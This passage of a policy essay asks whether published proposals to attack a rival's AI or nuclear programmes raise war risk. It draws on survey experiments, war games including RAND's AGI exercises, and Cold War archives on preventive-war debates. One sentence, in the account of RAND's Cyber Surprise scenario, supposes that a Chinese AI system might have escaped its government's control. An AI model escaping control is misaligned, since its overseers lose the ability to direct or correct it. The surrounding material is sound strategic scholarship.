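Most of the participants so far were Americans, but the Chinese public also matters, because it can make it harder for China's leaders to show restraint. In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran experiments in both countries to test whether people become less prone to the thinking behind the security dilemma when they consider how their country's actions look to the other side. The effect depended on what people already believed, and the exercise could make them more hostile as well as less, although Butterfield's view that a failure of imagination worsens the dilemma might suggest that it would help. For example, an American who tries to see AI the way Beijing does may conclude that Beijing is frightened, or that it has hostile plans.

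Threats can also strengthen the resolve they are meant to weaken, an effect Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang call provocation in *Coercion and Provocation*. They designed their survey experiments to rule out other explanations, such as people learning something new about the rival's strength. They found strong evidence that provocation happens, and weaker evidence that it comes from concern for honour, vengeance and reputation. If governments react the same way, a threat to sabotage a data centre could make its owner more determined to finish the project.

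Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied what happens in China when leaders publicly denounce foreign provocations. They used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment (a study of a real event that works somewhat like a controlled test). They argue that leaders who invoke a provocation face more public disapproval if they fail to act tough, even if the provocation is exaggerated or hypothetical. A published American proposal could serve as such a provocation, but much of its effect on Chinese opinion would depend on whether Beijing publicised it. A government wanting to keep its options open would have reason to ignore the proposal in public, whatever its analysts wrote in private.

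Leaders can sometimes make restraint look like success. In another experiment, run during the trade war between the United States and China, Quek and his co-authors found that certain descriptions of the outcome led the Chinese public to see backing down as winning, which made it less politically damaging. But when the United States described its own actions the same way, it could undermine the Chinese government's attempt to calm the dispute, even if the United States was the one backing down. An agreement on AI could run into the same trouble if each government told its citizens that the other had given in.

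### Players with a weapon against nuclear command

War games are less tightly controlled than surveys, but players can debate a decision for hours instead of making it in seconds. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the largest one relevant to disarming strikes, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared that it now ruled the region. In a more intense follow-up scenario, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

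Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four conditions. A team might have a cyber weapon that could cut the neighbour off from its nuclear forces, learn that the neighbour had such a weapon against it, both, or neither. The briefing described the weapon in nearly the same terms whoever held it, saying that it had a "high probability of success" but that nobody knew how long its effect would last.

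No team used nuclear weapons in the opening scenario. In the sequel 9 per cent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon:

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, opening scenario | Nuclear use, sequel |
|---|---|---|
| It has the cyber weapon, and the neighbour does not | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have the cyber weapon | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has the cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has it | 28% | 0% |

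Each group had only about 29 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams, and the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Teams that feared for their own command system did not rush to use their missiles before they could lose control of them. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious, and one said they doubted whether their deterrent was real.

Having the weapon encouraged wider attacks. In the sequel, 82 per cent of teams used it when only they had it, and 92 per cent used it when their neighbour had it too. Their most common reason was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Forty-three teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyber attack on its command system. Nineteen combined the cyber attack with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

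More than 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans for the sequel, although nothing in their briefing suggested that it existed or would work. Their confidence in it must have come from outside the game, and articles and films about hacking are possible sources.

These results appear to contradict the laboratory games, in which fear led people to attack. The difference is probably that attacking made the laboratory players safe, while a war-game team that doubted its own command system could not count on a successful strike and had to expect nuclear retaliation. If so, fear leads people to attack only when they think attacking will protect them. An article claiming that AI can disarm a nuclear power makes that belief more likely, at least in a government that expects to have the AI.

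Officials in the leading country may therefore be the readers whom such an article makes most dangerous. A government that sees itself as the likely victim is closer to the position of the vulnerable teams, which mostly held back from using nuclear weapons but took other risks. Several gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation. One team that had both the weapon and the vulnerability told commanders to respond with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded. These steps could deter an attack, but they make an accidental war more likely.

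Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, reasoning that if even a very effective weapon didn't influence players, a weaker one wouldn't either. The game therefore shows what people might do if they believed in a disarming weapon, but not how many officials would believe in one after reading about it.

General information about a rival's AI may have much less influence. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years of national security experience. Varying what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system had no observable effect on their strategy. One possible reason is that players who know only that a rival uses a lot of AI still don't know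 whom to attack or why waiting would be dangerous.

### RAND's exercises on AGI

Several recent exercises do give players reasons to think waiting might be dangerous. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants face a fictional crisis caused by advanced AI and discuss what the government should do. One report in the series covers 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026.

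Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks Washington for support. Participants realised they would have to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether building AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

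Participants who thought the first state to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Participants who stressed the dangers of the technology itself were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

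Participants in another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, talked openly about sabotage. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, RAND ran six sessions in 2025, and some players were former senior officials. In the scenario, China has built an AI that finds and repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies are losing access to Chinese networks. Cyber attacks then hit the American economy and Taiwan, but the evidence that China is responsible is inconclusive.

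Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a permanent shift in power. They lacked reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do and did not know how far comparable American models had come. They also could not be sure that China had ordered the attacks, since its AI might have escaped control.

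The exercises show that experienced people can talk themselves into preventive action on poor information, using the same arguments as the published essays. But the exercises cannot establish that the essays, or the beliefs in them, cause such choices. Every group faced a crisis that the designers had written to be alarming, and no comparison group faced a calmer one. Participants in Two Moonshots also chose among courses of action proposed by their simulated staff. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so people who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage.

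RAND has since begun to study preventive attack more directly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors in an AI race would use cyber attacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI development affect that choice. RAND describes what it has learned from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

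### Whom the players stand for

Only some of this research varies what people read or hear. Much of it varies what players can do or what they stand to gain, and it is relevant to public writing only if the writing changes beliefs about those things:

| Study | Participants | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|
| *War or Peace?*, second experiment | American adults recruited online | Description: an interview about trade with China |
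| GovAI | American public | Description: an article about an AI arms race |
| *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* | 42 people linked to LessWrong | Description: a crisis over a Chinese AI |
| CSIS | People with long national security experience | Information about a rival's capability |
| Schneider and colleagues | Officials, officers, academics, students and others | Capability: a cyber weapon, a weakness, both or neither |
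| Abbink and colleagues | Laboratory players | Incentive: the size of the power shift and the ability to commit |
| Predd and colleagues | Exercise participants advising an American president | Nothing: every group faced the same scenario |

Experiments with students and online workers can show whether fear leads to attack at all, but the participants risk only a few dollars. *War or Peace?* argues that the same psychology probably applies to leaders, who grew up in the same societies and watched the same news. It also acknowledges that party politics may influence politicians more than ordinary citizens, and that honour and reputation may matter more to soldiers.

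Leaders also decide with advisers, and groups behave differently from individuals. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then revised them less in response to new information. If governments are similar, one more article will change official opinion less than surveys of individuals suggest, but the first alarming account of a new technology may have a lasting influence. Groups can also restrain their members. One player in Schneider's game reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

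Experienced participants are a better stand-in for officials, although experience did not prevent overconfidence. Nuclear and cyber experts were among the players who used the cyber weapon in Schneider's game. The players' nationality is a bigger limitation. Seventy-one per cent of Schneider's players were American, and participants in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise advised an American president. These games can suggest how American officials might react to a Chinese breakthrough, but they are a poor guide to how Chinese officials read an American essay.

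A direct test would put former Chinese officials and policy analysts into teams advising their own government. Every team would receive the same intelligence about American AI, and would have to decide whether to race, accept mutual limits or admit inspectors. The organisers would randomly add one of four texts to the file:

- an article about an unrelated subject;
- an article by an independent academic explaining how AI might locate Chinese missile launchers, with no proposal to attack them;
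- the same article with a proposal to use this ability to disarm China;
- the article and proposal again, but under the name of an adviser to the American president.

Comparing the two versions without a proposal would show the effect of the technical claim. Adding the proposal would show how much more harm advocating an attack does than explaining how one might work, and changing the author would show how much the speaker's identity matters. Another group could receive the adviser's text as a leaked private memorandum, to test whether secrecy makes it more alarming. The organisers should record what teams expected Washington to do as well as their final decisions, since a text might reduce trust without changing policy.

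Such an experiment would be hard to run, even if Beijing allowed it. Suppose 60 per cent of teams accept limits after reading the unrelated article. The organisers would need about 40 teams for each text, or 800 people in total in teams of five, to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent. They would need nearly 400 teams for each text to detect a fall to 50 per cent, but Schneider and colleagues assembled only 115 teams in two years. A feasible version could show whether one proposal drastically changes the advice officials give, but it would probably miss a smaller effect that built up over years of reading.

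## Archives: private plans and public words about preventive war

Historians can compare what officials wrote to one another with what they told the public, though they cannot assign texts to governments at random. In three well-known cases between 1945 and 1969, a nuclear power considered a preventive attack on a rival but did not launch one. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and later China, and the Soviet Union then considered attacking China. The American government has released far more of its papers than the other two, so the record shows much more about why governments kept quiet than about how their targets reacted.

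### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and some famous people outside its government openly expressed the logic of fighting Stalin while that monopoly lasted. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among them. Gentile writes in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the idea of striking first spread widely after the Second World War and influenced planning, but that American leaders were "often cryptic" in advocating it because Americans prided themselves on never throwing the first blow.

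The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work. His article on 1949 to 1954, *A "Wasting Asset"*, is named for the shrinking American nuclear lead. In Powell's account, a shrinking advantage of this kind can lead to preventive war.

Secret studies gave reasons against preventive war. In May 1949, according to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that the United States could not win a war simply by dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. From February to April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. The team rejected preventive war because they thought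 most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. They also expected that bombing would not force a surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. But they did not rule out a pre-emptive attack, and wanted American forces ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for preventive war in a speech in Boston. TIME put the audience at 100,000 and reported that the call was deliberate. Matthews said that Americans should become "aggressors for peace" and accept "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", according to *What Are We Waiting For*, a set of research notes on the controversy. The administration disowned the speech, though Matthews kept his job. On 1 September, President Truman said in a broadcast that preventive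 war was a weapon of dictators.

Major General Orvil Anderson ran the Air War College in Alabama, where he privately lectured officers for three or four hours at a time on the advisability of an atomic attack on Russia. According to TIME's *The Five Nests*, when a local reporter asked him to put his views on the record, he said that he did not advocate preventive war but that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The head of the air force suspended him and called the service "an instrument for peace". TIME reported that Anderson's next command was a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics.

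He was rebuked for speaking in public. The magazine remarked that he "had said publicly what many a fighting man had said privately", and his lectures were well enough known that a newspaper had heard about them. Those who rebuked him distinguished between discussing an attack inside the government and appearing to speak for the government about one.

Moscow had little reason to find the rebukes reassuring, because the US government would have disowned the two men whether it opposed preventive war or was planning a surprise attack. Even some Americans were unconvinced. The National Guardian (1950), a left-wing weekly, put the word "repudiating" in quotation marks and ran the headline "Call for U.S. aggression is an old story". The same issue quoted a 1944 article by the president of General Electric, although he had written that he was not proposing a doctrine of aggression. A suspicious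 Soviet analyst could likewise have seen a pattern in statements by people who never coordinated with one another.

The public statements were also misleading about what an attack could achieve. Anderson later admitted that he had made up the number five. A Soviet officer might have taken it for American intelligence, and could not have known that the Joint Chiefs' own committee doubted that destroying seventy cities would be enough.

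Many Americans agreed with Matthews. *What Are We Waiting For* takes its title from a marching song that a supporter in New York wrote and sent him. According to the paper, such people saw the atomic bomb as a certain way to win and had no idea how many bombs the country had. The government kept that number secret, which probably contributed to their overconfidence.

It is hard to find any effect of the two men's words on Soviet conduct. In August 1945, five years before Matthews spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The American military build-up after the outbreak of the Korean War would also have given the Soviet Union reason to arm, even if Matthews and Anderson had said nothing.

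Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, also kept his private thoughts separate from his public statements. In a memorandum to his secretary of state that September, he wondered whether the United States might owe it to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose, if the alternative was an arms race it could not sustain. In August 1954 he told reporters that preventive war was impossible and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. By the end of that year, his administration's secret policy papers rejected it too, but a Soviet reader of his remarks to the press could not have known whether the secret papers matched them.

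### China, 1960 to 1964

Mao Zedong authorised a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. By 1963 President Kennedy thought that a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct from declassified papers how he and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, considered stopping it. The contrast between what officials did in private and what they said openly is clearest side by side:

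| When | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 1963 | Kennedy tells his National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban is to halt or delay a Chinese bomb | Kennedy announces that an American envoy will discuss a test ban in Moscow |
| 31 July and 1 August 1963 | A Pentagon official asks the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons | The next day, Kennedy calls China a "menacing situation" and says he would like to take "some steps now" |
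| September 1963 | Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discusses commando raids on the sites with the CIA and with Kennedy | Officials say that the State Department invited him, when in fact the head of the CIA did |
| September 1964 | Johnson accepts advice not to attack without provocation | A State Department spokesman says that a Chinese test may be near, but that China is a "long way" from being able to deliver a bomb |

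Kennedy's "steps" could have meant diplomacy, since his envoy had just finished negotiating the test ban. Anyone who knew about the Pentagon's request might have understood the word differently.

Taiwanese officials took part in the secret planning, and American officials approached the Soviet Union three times. In May 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who declined to discuss China. In July Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because countries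 without such weapons shouted the loudest. Bundy tried Dobrynin again in September 1964, and Dobrynin replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

Burr and Richelson suspect that Khrushchev also feared a leak. China was still formally a Soviet ally, and other communist parties would have been appalled to learn that he was discussing action against it with the Americans. By approaching him, the Americans gave him information that he could have passed to Beijing, though it is unknown whether he did.

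The American papers contain little about what Beijing learned, or when. It knew that Moscow was negotiating with Washington on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and protested bitterly. It could also read the American press. It continued its nuclear programme, tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Mao had decided to build a bomb eight years before Kennedy's remark, so American talk of stopping it cannot have started the programme, although it may have confirmed his reasons for wanting one. American officials understood those reasons. In a study of October 1963, State Department officials judged that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, according to the National Security Archive, the research institute where Burr and Richelson worked.

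On 4 September, six weeks before the test, William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and by then an assistant secretary of state, suggested that a speech by Secretary of State Dean Rusk might hint at preventive action, which would have ended Washington's official silence. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, objected at once. He argued that a warning would help China foil an attack, frighten other countries with the prospect of war, and give Beijing a justification for building the bomb. No one knows how Bundy replied, and Johnson's predictions were never tested. But his objections, which concerned a threat his own government would have issued, apply almost unchanged to a proposal to bomb a rival's data centres.

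### What secrecy made possible

Inside the government, people could consider extreme options without seeming to endorse them. When a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs in early 1963 how to make China accept a test ban, their report listed sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. In a covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". Forcing China to sign would not make it comply, and an American attack might lead to retaliation and a wider war. If the government had published the report, most foreign readers would have remembered the list rather than the memorandum.

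Robert Johnson told his superiors that their fear of a nuclear-armed China was exaggerated. His study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. Beijing would probably stay cautious, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. One White House official concluded that if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

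In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He thought destroying China's nuclear sites would remove the immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build bombs. But the Americans might not have found every site, and a successful attack would delay China's program by only four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson considered a covert raid the most politically feasible method if the United States could hide its role. He concluded, however, that the danger from a Chinese bomb did not justify the political damage or military risks of attacking.

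Lyndon Johnson said nothing in public about China's nuclear programme before the test, so he could drop the idea of attacking it without a public retreat. On 15 September 1964, in the middle of an election campaign, he decided not to attack unless the United States and China were already fighting, and his opponents could not accuse him of breaking a promise. Had Kennedy publicly vowed to prevent a Chinese bomb, audience costs would have made it much harder to let the test go ahead.

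Secrecy allowed restraint but did not cause it. The president's reasons for holding back included Moscow's refusal to help and his wish to avoid a war with China while the conflict in Vietnam was growing. Secrecy also protected the people who wanted an attack. The CIA and the Pentagon kept planning after Robert Johnson's first study had undermined the case for attacking, and public opposition might have stopped them sooner.

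### What secrecy cost

American planners misunderstood the programme they were thinking of destroying. They assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and they identified a plant at Baotou as the reactor that would make it. Baotou processed uranium. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that had produced its first satisfactory material by January 1964. That spring Robert Johnson still thought Lanzhou might never be finished. Taiwan's intelligence services had believed the plant was working in 1963, but Washington seems not to have trusted their report.

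Kennedy had mentioned Baotou when he asked Chiang about commando raids. A raid there might have disrupted China's supply of uranium, but it would not have destroyed the plutonium reactor that the Americans believed was there. In August 1964 American intelligence still predicted no test that year. The analysts learned what the bomb was made of only when aircraft collected debris from the explosion.

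More openness might have corrected some of this. Two scientists who advised the government, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA after the August estimate that it was wrong to assume plutonium. Few other experts had the clearance needed to make the same objection. But the best evidence was classified photographs of secret Chinese plants, so a public debate without them might have gone no better. Secrecy also did not cause every gap in the analysis. Robert Johnson's studies were available inside the government, yet Kennedy probably never saw the first one, and he died before Johnson finished the second.

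Some of the private discussion reached the press. In September and October 1963 Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to Kennedy and his advisers, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president and his inner circle had "agreed in principle" to keep China from becoming a nuclear power by whatever means. He called it a "technically easy problem" that a "few rather small bangs" would solve. The Joint Chiefs were less confident. They found that a conventional attack would need so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear one instead. Burr and Richelson do not identify Alsop's sources, and he may have exaggerated what he heard. A Chinese reader of his columns would have learned of the intention but not of the planners' doubts.

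That reader also could not have told an unauthorised leak from an authorised one. A year later, when Washington wanted to soften the impact of the Chinese test by announcing it in advance, the State Department's China analyst, Allen Whiting, indirectly leaked the news to CBS. Because officials sometimes leak on instruction, other leaks look more official than they may be.

Sharing the secret with Taiwan created a different problem, because the United States had encouraged an ally to plan raids and then had to disappoint it. The test alarmed Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, who demanded an attack on the nuclear sites before China could deliver a weapon. He and his wife kept asking for months, while Washington tried to reassure them.

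The most serious harm to relations with a rival may have come from keeping the arguments for restraint secret. Moscow and Beijing could read Americans arguing for an attack, including Matthews and Anderson in the newspapers and Alsop in his 1963 columns, while the government's reasons for deciding against one remained classified. NSC 68's rejection of preventive war stayed secret until 1975, and Robert Johnson's case against an attack was not public in 1963 either. Publishing Johnson's work would have had drawbacks because it also described methods of attack, but his general argument that China's bomb was tolerable could have appeared without the operational details.

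Rivals also learn from secrets that later become public. In 1988, historians documented the American discussions about China, and McGeorge Bundy dismissed them as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". By January 2001, when the National Security Archive (2001) publicised the fuller account by Burr and Richelson, evidence of contingency plans and talks with Taiwan had made that description hard to accept. A Chinese official can now read that Americans discussed raids on China's nuclear sites while hiding who had invited their Taiwanese guest. If American analysts stopped publishing proposals to attack Chinese AI projects, that official would have good historical reason to doubt that Washington had stopped considering such attacks.

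### The Soviet hints of 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and China resisted Soviet calls for talks about the border. On 18 August, after more fighting, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. The United States had asked the Soviet Union about China's nuclear sites five years earlier.

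The question soon became public. In late August the head of the CIA told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out foreign communist parties about such a strike, and the press reported it. In mid-September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist widely believed to work for the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible attack on China's nuclear test site. The Soviet government could disown him, but Chinese officials had reason to think he wrote with its permission. Moscow had never formally announced that it would attack, but the hints were public enough for Beijing to notice.

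China prepared for war and agreed to talk at almost the same time. On 28 August its leaders ordered the border regions to mobilise, and people in the cities dug shelters. On 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and they agreed to reopen border negotiations. But in October China's leaders feared that the talks might be cover for a surprise attack, so many of them left Beijing and the armed forces went on high alert. The talks opened on 20 October.

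Scholars still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders meant it. Burr and Richelson leave the question open. The political scientist Lyle Goldstein believes the Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike and held back only because they feared a long ground war with China, according to the historian Mark Moyar's review of his book. The Chinese preparations may have helped deter an attack, or the Soviet leaders may never have intended one.

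The timing suggests that the threat helped persuade China to negotiate, since Beijing had resisted talks for months and agreed to them within weeks of the hints. But the Soviet Union had also been moving large forces to the border, and its troops had defeated a Chinese unit in Xinjiang on 13 August. China might have agreed to talks because of this military pressure alone. Kosygin had also flown to Beijing to see Zhou, so Moscow was looking for a way to end the crisis too. Because the threat was unofficial, Zhou could accept negotiations without publicly giving in to an ultimatum, which fits Kurizaki's argument for private threats.

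If the hints did work, their effect was limited. The negotiations soon stalled, and the two countries signed no major border agreement until 1991. Partly out of fear of the Soviet Union, China also moved closer to the Soviets' main enemy, the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

The 1969 episode is weak support for using public threats to obtain an agreement on AI. The hints apparently came from a government with an army on the border, not from analysts with no control over military forces. They also accompanied a demand that China negotiate over the border, which it could do without giving up much. China kept its nuclear weapons and went on testing them. A threat to destroy AI projects would normally come with a demand to stop building them, and nothing in 1969 shows that China would have given up its bomb to avoid an attack.

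## How rivals answered earlier public talk of first strikes

In March 2006, two American political scientists wrote in *Foreign Affairs* magazine that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. By the end of the month, two senior Russian officials had raised the article with the American ambassador. This is the closest precedent for a government reading a foreign paper about disarming it with AI. Rivals have also responded to other public talk of first strikes since 1980, but that talk usually accompanied new weapons or a war, either of which could explain the response just as well.

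| Case | Public talk | What else was happening | How well the effect of talk can be isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet war scare, 1981–1983 | Speeches and articles about nuclear war | New missiles in Europe, plans for missile defence, military exercises | Poorly |
| Doctrine of pre-emption, 2002 | An official American strategy | War with Iraq, a dispute over North Korean uranium | Hardly at all |
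| Nuclear-primacy articles, 2006 | Two academic articles | Quarrels over missile defence and Iraq | Fairly well for the diplomatic reaction, poorly for weapons |
| China's nuclear expansion, from about 2020 | Two decades of American statements | Better American weapons, a trade war, tension over Taiwan | Hardly at all |

### The Soviet war scare

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The name comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

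Soviet officials could find alarming American statements in public sources. In 1980 the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne published "Victory Is Possible", an article about how the United States might fight and win a nuclear war. In March 1983 President Reagan announced plans for a missile defence, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plans an attempt to disarm his country. That November the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within minutes' flight of Soviet territory.

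In the same month NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that Soviet forces raised their alert level during the exercise and lowered it when the exercise ended. Air traffic in the Soviet Union also stopped.

American intelligence did not think Moscow was really afraid. According to a CIA analysis from December 1983, quoted by the National Security Archive, the Soviets were "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. They had a motive to exaggerate, since frightened West Europeans might have refused the new missiles.

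Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had been the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise, thought the agencies had been too complacent. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he complained to senior intelligence officials in a classified letter. According to the National Security Archive, the letter led to a full investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the president.

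The board's secret report of February 1990 found that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It concluded that Soviet leaders had believed the Americans were seeking "decisive strategic superiority", possibly to strike first, according to UNIAN's *Declassified document shows how close the US and Soviet Union came*. The board had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it had to infer what Soviet leaders believed largely from Western intelligence.

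Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes that the Able Archer exercise brought the Soviet Union close to launching a pre-emptive attack. He finds that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Soviet leaders could have feared for years that the United States wanted the ability to disarm them, and still not have believed that this exercise was the attack. The evidence for the long-term fear is better than the evidence that war nearly broke out in November 1983.

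It is still hard to say how much American rhetoric contributed to that fear. RYAN began two years before Reagan's missile-defence speech, though after NATO had announced the new missiles. The board's finding about "superiority" also suggests that the Soviets were thinking mainly about weapons. Speeches may have made them more likely to assume the worst about the weapons' purpose, but nobody can know how they would have reacted to the same missiles and milder speeches.

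Learning of Soviet fears may have made Reagan more conciliatory. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he publicly called for better relations, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershings. But he also faced an election in 1984, and a new Soviet leader took power in 1985, so the scare was at most one cause.

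### An official doctrine, and then a war

In March 2002 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed parts of a secret Pentagon review that discussed using nuclear weapons against seven countries, including China, Russia and North Korea. China protested sharply. That September the George W. Bush administration published a National Security Strategy which said that the United States would, if necessary, act "preemptively" against hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. The strategy broadened the idea of an imminent threat to cover what are really preventive attacks. It was declared government policy rather than an essay, and six months later American forces invaded Iraq.

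North Korea objected to the American statements themselves. In October 2002 its foreign ministry complained that Washington had placed it on an "axis of evil" with Iran and Iraq and made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The invasion of Iraq began two months later, so it cannot have caused the withdrawal, although North Korea could see that it was coming.

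But North Korea had other grievances in those months. In October American officials had accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil shipments promised under a 1994 agreement. North Korea's nuclear programme was also decades old. At most, the doctrine gave the country another reason to hurry and a public justification for doing so.

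After the invasion of Iraq, North Korea's government said that Iraq's disarming under inspection had helped to bring on the war instead of preventing it. A state that believes this will be reluctant to let inspectors into its data centres, whatever a treaty promises. North Korea's reaction to the text on first strikes can't be separated from its reaction to the war, because the war showed that the text was serious.

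Saddam Hussein, the most obvious target, does not seem to have believed the threat. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a published exchange of letters, cites a declassified American military study of the Iraqi leadership, which found that in the months before the invasion Saddam was "very confident" that the United States would not dare to attack. The political scientist Jeffrey Lantis adds that Iran kept enriching uranium even after a leak in April 2006 suggested that Pentagon planners were considering tactical nuclear weapons against its facilities. He concludes that American nuclear superiority gave Washington very little leverage over weaker states.

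### Two professors and the Kremlin

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who wrote the 2006 article, held no government posts. They gave a longer version of the argument in *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006). "MAD" is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Lieber and Press used Cold War methods to simulate a surprise peacetime attack on Russia, in which 2,890 American nuclear weapons fall on 799 targets. Russia's submarines are in port, its mobile missiles are in their garrisons, and its early-warning system gives its leaders too little time to respond.

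Critics attacked these assumptions. James Wirtz, another contributor to the 2007 exchange, wrote that they guaranteed the United States a successful first strike before the analysis began. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, pointed out in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that Russian planners expect a period of tension before any attack, which would let them disperse their missiles. The authors replied that their finding concerned Russia's ordinary peacetime posture, and that Podvig's research had reached a similar conclusion.

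Press wanted to open a debate about American nuclear policy, according to *Professor stirs nuclear discussion* (2006), an article in The Observer, the student newspaper at Lieber's university. Lieber and Press had not called for an attack. Lieber had expected controversy, but not the kind they got.

The best record of the Russian reaction is U.S. Embassy Moscow's *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (2006), a confidential cable, since leaked, that Ambassador William Burns sent to Washington on 31 March. A deputy foreign minister had raised the nuclear primacy article with Burns on 28 March, and a Kremlin foreign policy adviser did so two days later. Burns told them that it reflected its authors' views and badly misrepresented American policy. In public, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov called the article "not serious", and the commander of Russia's missile forces said Russia could develop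 weapons to get past any missile defence.

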